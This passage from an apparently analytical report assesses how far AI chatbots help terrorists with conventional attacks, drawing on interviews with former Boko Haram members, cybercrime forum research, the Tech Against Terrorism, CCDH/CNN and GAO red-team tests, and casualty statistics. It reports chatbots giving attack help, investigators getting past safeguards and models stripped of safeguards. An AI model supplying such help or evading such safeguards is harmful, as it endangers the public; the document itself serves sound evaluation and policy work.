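Published accounts disagree about when Juelich did the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them mostly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The later dates fit better with a report in ADF Magazine that the interviewees, mostly mid-level commanders and technical specialists, were last involved with the group in 2024. Either way, they were describing much weaker models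 than those now available. A group organised the same way could get better technical help today if it could still get past the safeguards.

Testimony from 27 people who used the tools, or worked alongside those who did, is much better evidence than a line in a police statement. These people have left the group, though, and may remember the successes best. They say explosives became more powerful and small units became better coordinated, but the factions were also getting training and equipment from Islamic State during these years, and either could explain part of the improvement.

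Juelich doesn't measure how much AI helped or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. One passage from her report, quoted by ASIS International, comes close when it describes operations, such as coordinated drone attacks, "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". But that passage compares several enhancements with one, rather than a group that has AI with the same group without it.

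### Eighteen deaths in training

Fighters from Islamic State West Africa Province wanted to cross the trenches protecting military bases. They had seen motorcycles jump in a film and used AI to work out how to do the same. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Ingram adds in *The Handler Was the App* that they went on to take the base.

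This was creative but involved little invention. The fighters adopted an ordinary vehicle and emulated something they had seen on a screen, and only its use against a trench was new. The AI model could give them explicit knowledge about the jump but not the tacit knowledge of how to ride. If the 26 riders were the only ones who tried, about 70% of them died in the attempt. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," but the motorcycle riders still needed trial and error even with AI.

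The episode was a failure for most of the individuals, but less clearly for the organisation, which could lose eighteen men and still have eight who had learned the skill. A lone actor who tried an equally difficult idea would have had about a 30% chance of surviving to use it. An evaluator who looked only at the model's answer would probably have recorded a success, because the steps were good enough for some riders to follow.

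### What a lone actor lacks

The faction also had mechanics to prepare the motorcycles and a unit whose job was to ask the AI questions. A lone actor has to recognise a problem, describe it well enough to get a useful answer, judge whether the answer is right and act on it, all by himself. A beginner is likely to be worst at judging the answer. In an AI unit, several people can check the answer, and the fighters report back on what happened.

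The factions could also ask outside trainers for help when they got stuck, whereas most lone actors prepare without any outside help, let alone a trained AI unit. The results of Juelich's interviews are therefore a poor estimate of what a lone actor could get from the same models. They are closer to an upper limit on what those models could do for people with conventional weapons, a lot of practice and few scruples.

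A lone actor might gain more in some respects. Islamic State already had experts who could travel to Nigeria, whereas a chatbot may be the only adviser for someone with no contacts. A lone actor also doesn't have to persuade a commander before trying a suggestion. The Las Vegas and Pirkkala attackers would both fit this description, but there is no public evidence that the advice made either attack more harmful.

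Boko Haram's use of AI supports Brobst's complaint that developers underrate conventional threats. Everything the former members described, from explosives to small-unit tactics, falls outside the capability thresholds in the frontier safety frameworks. Some former members also said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, and Juelich argues that governments and developers should take seriously the risk that terrorists will turn to AI for help with chemical and biological ones. The two conclusions are compatible, but the interviews document the use of AI only for conventional methods, and no more than an interest in mass-casualty weapons.

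### A larger sample of people with bad intentions

Cybercriminals leave far more evidence of how they use AI than violent extremists do. Researchers can read what thousands of them tell one another without waiting for arrests, but cybercriminals want money or status, so their choices are only a rough guide to those of terrorists. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels for AI-related words. They found 97,895 discussions started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. A computer model sorted the discussions by topic, and two researchers closely analysed a sample of about 3,200, one of whom also read more than 20,000 others.

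They compare their findings with two possible futures. In one, AI agents run most of a criminal business, so an individual can buy software that does the work of a gang. In the other, which they call "vibercrime", chatbots help more beginners get into cybercrime and make experts somewhat more productive, but the business stays much the same.

Forum members were very interested in chatbots advertised as having no safety restrictions, but Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully to learn or to build working tools. Most of those who benefited from AI in programming could already program. They used it for ordinary tasks such as finding errors, often in a legitimate job or a hobby, and needed their own programming skill to notice when its answers were wrong. Beginners who wanted to commit a crime got more use out of other people's scripts than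 out of AI.

AI brought larger changes to businesses that had long relied on volume and automation. People used it to fill websites with text for advertising revenue, to run social media bots and to handle more conversations in romance scams. They adopted AI where it made an existing scheme cheaper, and many reported that the profits were small.

This resembles the record on lone attackers in several ways. Members of underground forums seldom produce new technology and mostly adapt or reuse what companies and researchers have made. A tested script appeals to them in the same way that a proven method of attack appeals to lone attackers. New members also come for company and an identity, which a chatbot that teaches hacking doesn't provide. If violent extremists are similar, an AI tutor would replace only part of what they get from an online community.

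Hughes and colleagues also found compelling evidence that safeguards work. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them were harder to find and soon stopped working. Freely downloadable models aren't updated to block these workarounds, but users found them slower, less capable and demanding to run. At about the same time, Boko Haram's trained units described refusals as manageable. The units were plausibly more persistent and better supported than the forum members. If so, a safeguard could stop many lone actors and still fail against an organisation.

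The forums give an incomplete picture, because someone with a profitable method has good reason not to describe it to competitors, and professional gangs and government hackers mostly work elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues answer that people on these forums also make money and reputations by selling and teaching methods, so a real breakthrough should have left more traces. That argument is fair for low-level crime but not for the best-organised criminals. Hughes and colleagues also mention an earlier Anthropic report on groups that used its coding assistant for cyber-espionage. By Anthropic's account, even those groups mainly automated widely available tools to work at a larger scale.

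Findings like this can become outdated quickly. According to an update with data up to July 10, 2026, forum members began using Claude for programming in large numbers in January, as legitimate programmers did, and complaints about unmaintainable AI-written code became more common. Beginners still reported that they needed expertise to produce anything useful. The data end less than two months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, so they don't cover what forum members do with models that need less skill from the user.

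The study's argument about laboratory tests may be its most useful part for misuse evaluations in general. What experienced researchers can get a model to do is a poor guide to what criminals will adopt, even when the result is impressive, because an older and simpler method may take less money or effort. Hughes and colleagues make this point about hacking, but it applies equally to a lone attacker with a car, a knife or a gun.

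### What they would have done without AI

In nearly all these cases, AI replaced another source of help. For the Las Vegas soldier, it probably replaced a search engine or his own colleagues, and for the forum members, a website where programmers answer questions. Boko Haram could have relied more on Islamic State's trainers, who were already passing on other skills by the same route.

The British police files suggest that, for many lone actors, AI would replace a manual they already own. Kempkey and colleagues point out that decades of freely available manuals did not produce a surge in sophisticated attacks. They argue that a human mentor can help more, but every conversation with another person risks exposing the plot to the police. AI offers some of a mentor's flexibility without involving anyone else.

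Data on American plots give a rough idea of how much this privacy could matter. Figures from Jensen and colleagues imply that informants or undercover officers exposed roughly 16% of all mass-casualty plots, about twice the share that failed through error or a faulty weapon. If chatbots let all of those plotters avoid the person who exposed them, that could prevent more failures than perfect technical advice would. The real effect would be much smaller, because many plotters meet informants while looking for friends or weapons, and others would be caught some other way, perhaps by the company that runs the chatbot.

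Kempkey and colleagues assess AI's effect with a risk formula similar to Murray and colleagues', but with only three factors: attempt rate, success rate and severity. The formula is meant for catastrophic terrorism, but the same three factors are useful for smaller attacks. They rate how likely each factor is to increase, using the scale of British intelligence analysts, on which "unlikely" means about 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75% and "highly likely" 80–90%. They rate both AI-assisted planning and the skills that people bring back from wars.

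| Source of help | Period | More attempts | More successes | Greater severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted planning | Near term | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
| AI-assisted planning | As AI advances | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| Skills from conflict zones | Near term | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
| Skills from conflict zones | As AI advances | Unlikely | Highly likely | Realistic possibility |

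Kempkey and colleagues are more confident that battlefield experience will make attacks succeed in the near term than that AI advice will, as the research on tacit knowledge would lead one to expect. Unlike experience, though, AI could make more people want to attack by encouraging those who would otherwise have thought an attack was beyond them. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI's effect on the severity of attacks to stay limited as long as attackers have to obtain materials, build something and use it without being caught. AI agents that can act as well as advise might take over part of that work.

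These percentages express confidence that a rate will rise, not by how much, so a 60% chance of a tiny increase and a 60% chance of a doubling would get the same rating. The evidence behind the ratings for AI-assisted planning is also more limited than it may look, because it draws on Broekaert and Webber's 2025 cases, including Las Vegas, which other assessments also use. Expert reports that reach similar conclusions from the same few attacks don't independently confirm one another.

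The list of cases depends on what counts as AI. Kempkey and colleagues include the New Orleans truck attack. If they include it because of the attacker's smart glasses, AI's contribution was very small, since an ordinary camera would have done much the same job. A tracker that counted the deaths as AI-linked would still add one of the deadliest attacks of the period to its total.

Researchers could learn more by examining complete chat histories after a trial. They could check whether the attacker followed the advice, whether it was correct, and whether the attacker had already found it elsewhere. It would still be hardest to establish whether the person would have attacked at all without AI. On technical help, the public record shows only that attackers have used AI to prepare conventional attacks, and that one large organisation says it fought better as a result. No public case has yet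 shown a lone actor doing something with AI that he clearly could not have done without it.

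## Tests built around conventional violence

The frontier safety frameworks set no thresholds for conventional attacks, so the best public evidence on whether chatbots help with them comes from outside the industry. A counter-terrorism non-profit, a campaign group working with CNN, and the US Congress's auditor have all posed as attackers and recorded the chatbots' answers. Each found that popular chatbots often helped, but only the non-profit is known to have compared that help with web search results.

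### Three tests

Tech Against Terrorism built its benchmark, published in July 2026, from a list of about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI. It tested 26 of these on 27 models, asking each model roughly 90 questions, or almost 2,500 in total. Hadley (2026), the organisation's executive director, calls this first run "deliberately modest" in *Guardrails Under Test*. The testers asked each question once and never followed up.

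The models refused outright 57% of the time, and another 15% of the time they began with a refusal but then gave the content. The organisation judged that about a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a search would easily find. If none of the outright refusals did so, about a quarter of the remaining responses were no better than a search.

These averages depend on the mix of models. Twenty-three of the 27 were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. Third parties had already removed the safeguards from two of the models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model faced the same number of questions, leaving these two out would raise the refusal rate to about 61% and could lower the share of useful responses to about 27%.

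Hadley regards all the figures as a lower bound, since a real user would keep talking. That is fair for what the models would disclose, but real attackers might benefit less than the figures suggest, because they might misunderstand a good answer or fail to act on it.

In October the organisation released results for more than 130 models. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". Under the second condition, a model with a one in 200 chance of fully answering each such question would fail about 63% of the time if asked 200 of them. That strictness is defensible, because one full answer may be all an attacker needs, but it groups a model that gives one such answer with a model that always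 complies.

The October figure doesn't show whether models had become safer since July. It is a share of models, whereas the July figure of a third is a share of responses, and it depends on which models the testers chose. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that every model whose safeguards had been removed failed, so including more of these models would raise the failure rate.

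The October results are most informative about these modified models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 97 in its standard version and about 3 without its safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism also found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that promote models without safeguards.

Hadley argues that a powerful model of this kind would meet nearly all the criteria researchers use to explain terrorists' choice of technology. It is cheap, adaptable and hard to detect, and no company can suspend the user's account. But the cybercriminals Hughes and colleagues studied had trouble with such models, and Hadley acknowledges that the largest are too big for a home computer. Tech Against Terrorism found one extremist chatbot but no other evidence that extremist organisations were using such tools.

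The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. Its researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and acted out 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and bombings. AI CERTs' *Chatbots and Dual-Use Threat Mitigation After Killer Apps Report* gives the number as nine, with Irish and American personas, so the 18 are probably nine scenarios run in two countries. Each chatbot gave 72 responses, 720 in total.

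Overall, the chatbots helped about 75% of the time and discouraged the user 12% of the time. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%, while only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 responses and discouraged the user in 76%. By these figures, Claude gave nearly two-thirds of the discouraging responses in the study, and the other nine chatbots discouraged the user about 5% of the time on average.

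Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases. A handler's encouragement may have kept the hesitant bomber in Germany from giving up.

Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. Seventy-two responses are enough to distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but not to rank chatbots with similar scores, especially since responses to the same scenario are probably alike. The persona also narrows the study. A company may apply stricter rules to a child's account, so the results for an adult could be better or worse.

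In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on infrastructure, and ran each test once. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October 16 and released on November 18, describes the tests.

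GAO judged that all four chatbots produced feasible information for an attack within 12 hours. The safeguards reacted in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them every time. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb-squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

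All four runs succeeded, but four is a very small sample. Even if all four chatbots were equally easy to misuse, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of only about 50%. GAO also withheld which chatbot gave which result, so outsiders can't use the test to compare companies.

The investigators had another advantage over a real attacker, because they lost nothing if an account was suspended. A plotter might take a suspension as a sign that the police were coming and give up, though that fear would not always be justified. Security Management reports that OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker for breaking its rules but did not refer the case to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

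### Which requests the models refused

Tech Against Terrorism's results by category are the most direct evidence on whether safeguards follow evaluators' priorities. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, firearms acquisition and improvised chemical weapons. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security (how to avoid detection), agentic planning and autonomous operations. Hadley infers that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

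The pattern doesn't match the frontier safety frameworks very well. If developers protected only against what their thresholds cover, models would refuse requests about chemical weapons more often than requests about bombs, but the benchmark found the reverse. One possible reason is that the frameworks deal with chemical weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, and an improvised weapon may fall below that level. Another is that developers have protected against the most recognisable dangers, and a bomb is what most people imagine when they think of a dangerous question to a chatbot. The explosives figure is still evidence against the strong form of Brobst's complaint, because developers have clearly worked on at least one conventional threat.

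Another possible explanation for the low rates is that many people ask about these subjects for lawful reasons. Cooks and collectors ask about knives, and many Americans buy guns legally. Advice on avoiding surveillance is useful to journalists and to people hiding from a violent partner. A developer that trained a model to refuse most of these requests would turn away many honest users for every attacker it hindered. Far fewer people have a good reason to ask how to make a bomb, so a developer can refuse those requests without turning away many honest users.

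This explanation works well for knives, guns and secrecy, but poorly for improvised chemical weapons. Some people ask about dangerous chemicals to avoid accidents, but it is hard to see why that would make models three times as likely to answer a question about a weapon. Tech Against Terrorism also considers every request in the benchmark harmful, though some may look innocent to a model that has no other information about the user.

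Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking each model matched pairs of questions in every category, one that only an attacker would ask and one that a lawful user would ask. If a model answered both questions about knives but refused both about explosives, its safeguards would be responding to the subject, and the developer would have guarded against the misuse of explosives more than the misuse of knives, deliberately or not. If the model refused only the attacker's question in both categories, its safeguards would be distinguishing attackers from lawful users, and neither subject would be neglected.

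Developers may also have chosen to protect most heavily against the weapons that can kill the most people. A bomb can kill far more people than a knife, and few attackers need a chatbot's help to use a knife. On this view, a low refusal rate for edged weapons does little harm. But models also usually complied with requests about how to avoid detection, and that matters more because detection stops far more mass-casualty plots than technical failure does.

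There are two reasons to be cautious about the category figures. If Tech Against Terrorism spread its questions evenly, each model received only three or four for each use case, so a few unusually easy or difficult questions could have changed a category's rate substantially. The gap between 80% and a third is probably too large to have arisen this way, but smaller gaps might not be. The figures also average over all 27 models, only four of which were closed models that their developers run themselves. Those four supplied about 15% of the responses, so the averages are weak evidence about the priorities of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Refusal rates by category for each developer would be much better evidence.

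### Why a refusal rate doesn't measure uplift

A model's refusal rate, the share of requests it declines, can make its uplift, the extra help it gives an attacker, look smaller or larger than it is. A model that refused 99 requests but answered the hundredth with rare, accurate information could do more harm than one that answered all 100 with advice from a newspaper.

The standard and modified versions of Llama started with essentially the same knowledge, yet one scored 97 and the other about 3, so the score mostly reflects the model's willingness to help. A small model may know too little to help an attacker much even when it never refuses, and Hadley notes that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse. Hadley wants benchmarks to measure willingness and uplift separately, because a model that agrees to help but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that refuses reliably.

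The three tests differ in how close they come to measuring uplift.

| Test | What counted against the chatbot | Who judged | Comparison without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | Usable help beyond a web search | Not stated | Automated web searches |
| CCDH and CNN | Helping a user who seemed to be planning violence | Human annotators, with validation by experts | None reported |
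| GAO | Information sufficient for an attack | Investigators and outside experts | An estimate of weeks or months |

Tech Against Terrorism used software to run web searches equivalent to each request and collect what a competent person could have found in a comparable time. Graders then assessed how much the model's answer added. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, they also had to consider the answer's accuracy, since a confident but wrong answer would not help an attacker. By this standard, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on these weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

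Hadley makes a real attempt at a baseline by comparing AI answers with web search results, but doesn't test what people can do with either. An answer can contain more information than a search without making the reader more able to carry out an attack. Hadley also doesn't say whether people or another AI model graded the answers, or how often two graders agreed. Web search may be too weak a baseline for the many lone actors who already own a manual.

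CCDH used a different standard. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that CCDH's study relied on human annotation and expert validation. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, thinks the requests should have met with "an immediate and total refusal". That is a reasonable demand of a chatbot whose user appears to be planning a murder, even if the same facts are available in any library. The study therefore tests whether chatbots recognise danger, which is useful to know, but its 75% figure does not estimate how often chatbots made an attack easier.

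GAO's experts assessed whether the information would be enough for an attack. A bomb-squad commander is well qualified to spot a plan that can't work. But the same experience makes it harder to judge what a beginner would do with a plan, because an expert may unknowingly fill in missing steps, which are often tacit knowledge.

GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" but says the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That could matter a great deal, since a plotter who spends less time preparing has fewer chances to lose interest or get caught. The time saved is an estimate, though, because GAO describes no second team that did the same work without AI. GAO also says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and a lone actor might well be slower than its investigators.

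Specialists disagree about how much such savings matter. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Hadley concedes that a determined person will find most information eventually, but argues that the models help people without much time or ability get further and faster. Hadley worries most about the models' ability to hold a conversation, comparing a chatbot to a coach and a website to a manual. Rueben Dass, whose work on terrorist innovation emphasises skill and hardware, expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that AI will make them more successful.

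Neither the July benchmark nor a refusal rate can settle this disagreement, because a coach works over many conversations and the benchmark stops after one answer. The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark that would come closer. They plan to use AI to simulate whole conversations with a user at risk of turning to violence, and to assess how the chatbot behaves. This could reveal whether a chatbot gradually becomes more encouraging, but not whether it would have persuaded a real user.

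### What a trial with people would add

None of these tests is an equivalent, for conventional attacks, of the March 2026 trial of novices on biosecurity tasks. Researchers couldn't ask volunteers to build weapons, but they could use harmless tasks that require similar skills, such as finding the fault in an unfamiliar electronic kit or organising a complicated event on a small budget.

Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to work with search alone, search and a written manual, or search and a chatbot. Graders who didn't know each person's group would score the results. Comparing the manual and chatbot groups would show whether a chatbot can replace some of the practical training that most lone actors lack. If the manual group did just as well, the chatbot's usable answers would have little practical value for someone who already had a manual.

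Such a trial wouldn't have to be enormous. If 20% of people could complete a task without AI, a trial with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% with AI. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take far more people, but even that smaller rise could be worth knowing about if many people were trying.

Researchers could also record two things that existing tests don't measure: how long people took, which would check GAO's estimate of the time saved, and how often people with a chatbot wrongly believed they had succeeded. Misplaced confidence could lead more people to attempt an attack and more of those attempts to fail. A test that grades only the text of an answer can't detect either effect.

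Volunteers would still be poor stand-ins for attackers in some ways. They have no grievance, don't fear arrest and stop when the session ends, while a lone actor may prepare for months. Like a capability test, the trial would mainly improve the estimate of the probability of success, which is one factor in the risk formula.

### The companies' replies

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, told GAO in comments on its findings that they continually test their systems and use several layers of security to catch wrongdoing, ABC News reports. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, acknowledged these assurances but concluded that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous.

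Kitson reports that Meta responded to the October benchmark by saying that it tests its systems rigorously and that its terms forbid illegal or malicious use. Terms of use are a weak protection for a model that anyone can download, since Meta can't see who has broken them. Gizmodo reports that Meta and Microsoft also said they had made fixes after the CCDH study.

The companies' layers of security are the strongest part of their defence. A benchmark that records only a model's answers doesn't measure whether a system later flags the conversation, bans the user or alerts the police. In GAO's test, some of these measures delayed the investigators but didn't stop them.

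OpenAI announced its limits on detail about past mass attacks two weeks after GAO completed its report. OpenAI had already seen enough of the findings to comment on them, but it was also facing a lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so the test may have had little influence on the decision.

Many of the results may be out of date. CCDH tested the chatbots a year ago and GAO in the spring, and the companies have since changed the safeguards and the models. Safer behaviour reduces the help an attacker gets, while greater ability increases it, so we can't tell from the claimed improvements whether an attacker would now get more help or less. GAO could find out by repeating its test on the current versions, several times for each chatbot, with a second team using ordinary web searches for comparison.

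## Why evaluators concentrate on biology and cyber, and whether the reasons hold

Developers have serious reasons for testing biology and cybersecurity more thoroughly than bombs and guns. A deliberate pandemic could kill so many people that even a small rise in its probability might matter more than a large rise in ordinary attacks. AI also adds little to an attack that needs little skill, since the attacker could have managed without it.

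Whether this justifies the current balance of testing depends on how likely a catastrophe was before AI, how much AI changes that likelihood, and how much it improves conventional attacks. Researchers have begun to measure what AI adds in biology and cybersecurity, but the rest is largely guesswork, and the answer can depend on those guesses.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people attempt 100 conventional attacks a year, that each success kills two people, and that AI raises the success rate from 20% to 25%. Suppose also that once a century, or 0.01 times a year, someone attempts a biological attack that would kill a million people if it worked, and that AI doubles its chance of working. The extra deaths a year are the number of attempts a year, times the rise in the success rate, times the deaths per success.

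| Attack (invented numbers) | Attempts per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Deaths per success | Extra expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100 | 20% | 25% | 2 | 10 |
| Biological, higher starting chance | 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Biological, lower starting chance | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1,000,000 | 1 |

If the biological attack had a 0.1% chance of working without AI, AI adds as many deaths through biology as through conventional attacks. At 1%, it adds ten times as many through biology, and at 0.01%, ten times as many through conventional attacks. An uplift trial can show whether AI doubles people's success at a task, but nobody has measured how often a real biological attack would succeed without AI.

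The number can't be estimated from the record of past attacks either. At a starting chance of 0.1%, the attack would succeed about once in 100,000 years. Fifty years without a successful attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 6% a year, which is 6,000 times the assumed rate.

The example also assumes the number of attempts stays fixed. If AI also led 50% more people to attempt conventional attacks, the extra deaths from those attacks would be 35 instead of 10. A similar rise in biological attempts would double the extra deaths from biology.

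Evaluators can consider more than expected deaths. A society might recover more easily from fifty years of bombings than from one pandemic that killed the same number of people, which is a reason to give the pandemic extra weight. How much a safeguard hinders legitimate users also matters. Few people have a legitimate need for help with the most dangerous virology, so a developer can justify restricting it even if the threat is very unlikely.

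### Why a few attacks cause so many deaths

The history of terrorism gives the severity argument some support, because a handful of attacks account for a large share of the deaths. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. The 9,101 fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each. The deadliest, on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all deaths in the data.

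Such data have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Human heights have no heavy tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as average. Clauset and colleagues calculate that if American heights kept roughly the same average but followed the same kind of curve as attacks, about 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

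The curve in question is a power law:

**p(x) ∝ x^(−α)**

Here x is the number of deaths in an attack and p(x) is how common attacks of that size are. The exponent α is how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) puts it at 2.4, give or take 0.1, based on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. With an α of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10.

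The physicist Mark Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives a formula for the share of a country's wealth that its richest people hold. It works equally well for deaths. If W is the share of deaths caused by the deadliest fraction P of attacks, then:

**W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))**

With α at 2.4, the deadliest 1% of attacks cause about 27% of the deaths. That share would be 35% with α at 2.3 and 22% at 2.5, and both values of α are within Clauset and Woodard's margin of error.

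The formula also applies only above a minimum death toll, because the power law fits only attacks with at least 12 deaths in the 2007 study and at least 10 in the 2013 one. In the 2007 data, 547 attacks meet that threshold, about 6% of the deadly ones, so "the deadliest 1%" means five or six attacks. The formula doesn't describe how deaths are distributed among the other 94% of deadly attacks, which include most of those by lone actors.

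Clauset and Wiegel's *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) reports that the power law also fails when attacks are separated by region or by tactic, such as hostage-taking or suicide bombing, though it still holds when they are separated by weapon. The worldwide curve may therefore be a mixture of several processes. Lone actors could have their own curve, which these studies don't estimate.

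### How far the past can be extended

Clauset and Woodard tested whether September 11 was a statistical outlier. They removed it from the data, which left a 2007 truck bombing in Iraq, with about 500 deaths, as the deadliest attack. They drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the deadliest attacks in each sample, and calculated the chance that at least one attack in the forty years of data would have been as deadly as September 11.

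The power law gave a 30% to 35% chance, depending on where the tail was set to start. Two other heavy-tailed curves, which the data could not distinguish from the power law, gave 19% and 11%. These figures are all too high for September 11 to count as a statistical fluke. But they differ by a factor of three, even though the attack was only five or six times as large as the biggest one left in the data.

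An attack that killed a million people would be about 2,000 times as large as that one. Taken literally, a power law with an exponent of 2.4 would produce such an attack about once in 60,000 years at the 2007 rate of terrorism. An exponent of 2.3 would make it once in 19,000 years, and 2.5 once in 190,000. These figures are too uncertain to base a policy on, because the break-even point in the invented example falls within their range, and the range leaves out the chance that the power law is the wrong curve.

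The forecasts also assume that the process producing attacks stays much the same. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013), which introduced the study in a statistics journal, notes that discussants questioned whether attacks are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. Copying between attackers is enough to make independence doubtful. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) raises the problem of predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept that technology changes over time and probably affects how many people attacks kill. AI is one such change, so a forecast that leaves it out can't show how much difference it makes.

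### The tail by weapon

Heavy tails are a reason to test for catastrophes, but not necessarily biological ones. Clauset and colleagues fitted separate curves for different weapons, counting people injured as well as killed.

| Weapon | Attacks | Average killed or injured | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274 | 1.5 |
| Fire | 133 | 17 | 1.9 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4 | 2.4 |
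| Explosives | 4,869 | 19 | 2.5 |
| Knives | 254 | 2 | 2.6 |

Chemical and biological weapons have by far the heaviest tail. Newman's formula breaks down when the exponent is below 2, because essentially all the harm then comes from the largest events. At first glance, this is the best statistical argument for concentrating on these weapons.

The high average casualty count for chemical and biological attacks rests almost entirely on the sarin attack in Tokyo, which accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties. The other 18 attacks average about 11, which is lower than the average for explosives. Clauset and colleagues also warn that the Tokyo figure is too high. The history of chemical and biological terrorism is too short to show how bad the next attack could be, so developers who fear a pandemic have to argue from biology instead, on the grounds that a disease, unlike a bomb, can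 spread.

Clauset and Woodard found that explosives contributed most to the estimated chance of an attack as large as September 11, followed by fire and firearms. They write that chemical and biological attacks can be very large but contribute less because they have been "rare at all sizes". For 2012 to 2021, their power-law model gave a 12% chance of another attack on that scale if there were about 400 deadly attacks a year, and 46% if there were 2,000. By this reasoning, a technology that made ordinary attacks more common would also make a very large one more likely. This applies less to lone actors, because organisations carried out the largest attacks.

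### Novices in the laboratory

If biological attacks have been rare because they are difficult, AI could make the historical record irrelevant by removing the difficulty. Researchers first tested whether AI improves attack plans. In a 2024 RAND study, teams planned a biological attack with or without a chatbot's help, and their plans did not differ significantly in quality. But the chatbots sometimes refused to help and were far weaker than today's.

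By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists in written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial that found novices with AI about four times as accurate as those with only internet search, the novices with AI also outperformed experts on some tasks, though all the tasks were done on a computer (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). (This is not the Zhang who proposed the taxonomy of attackers.)

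In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that harmlessly modelled making a virus. The staff judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

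The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that AI would help a lot, and outside specialists and experienced forecasters had also predicted a large benefit.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks, as the planners assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the core tasks, as forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
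| Completed the core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed the cell-culture task, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters overestimated both the novices and the AI. Still, the trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people finished. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

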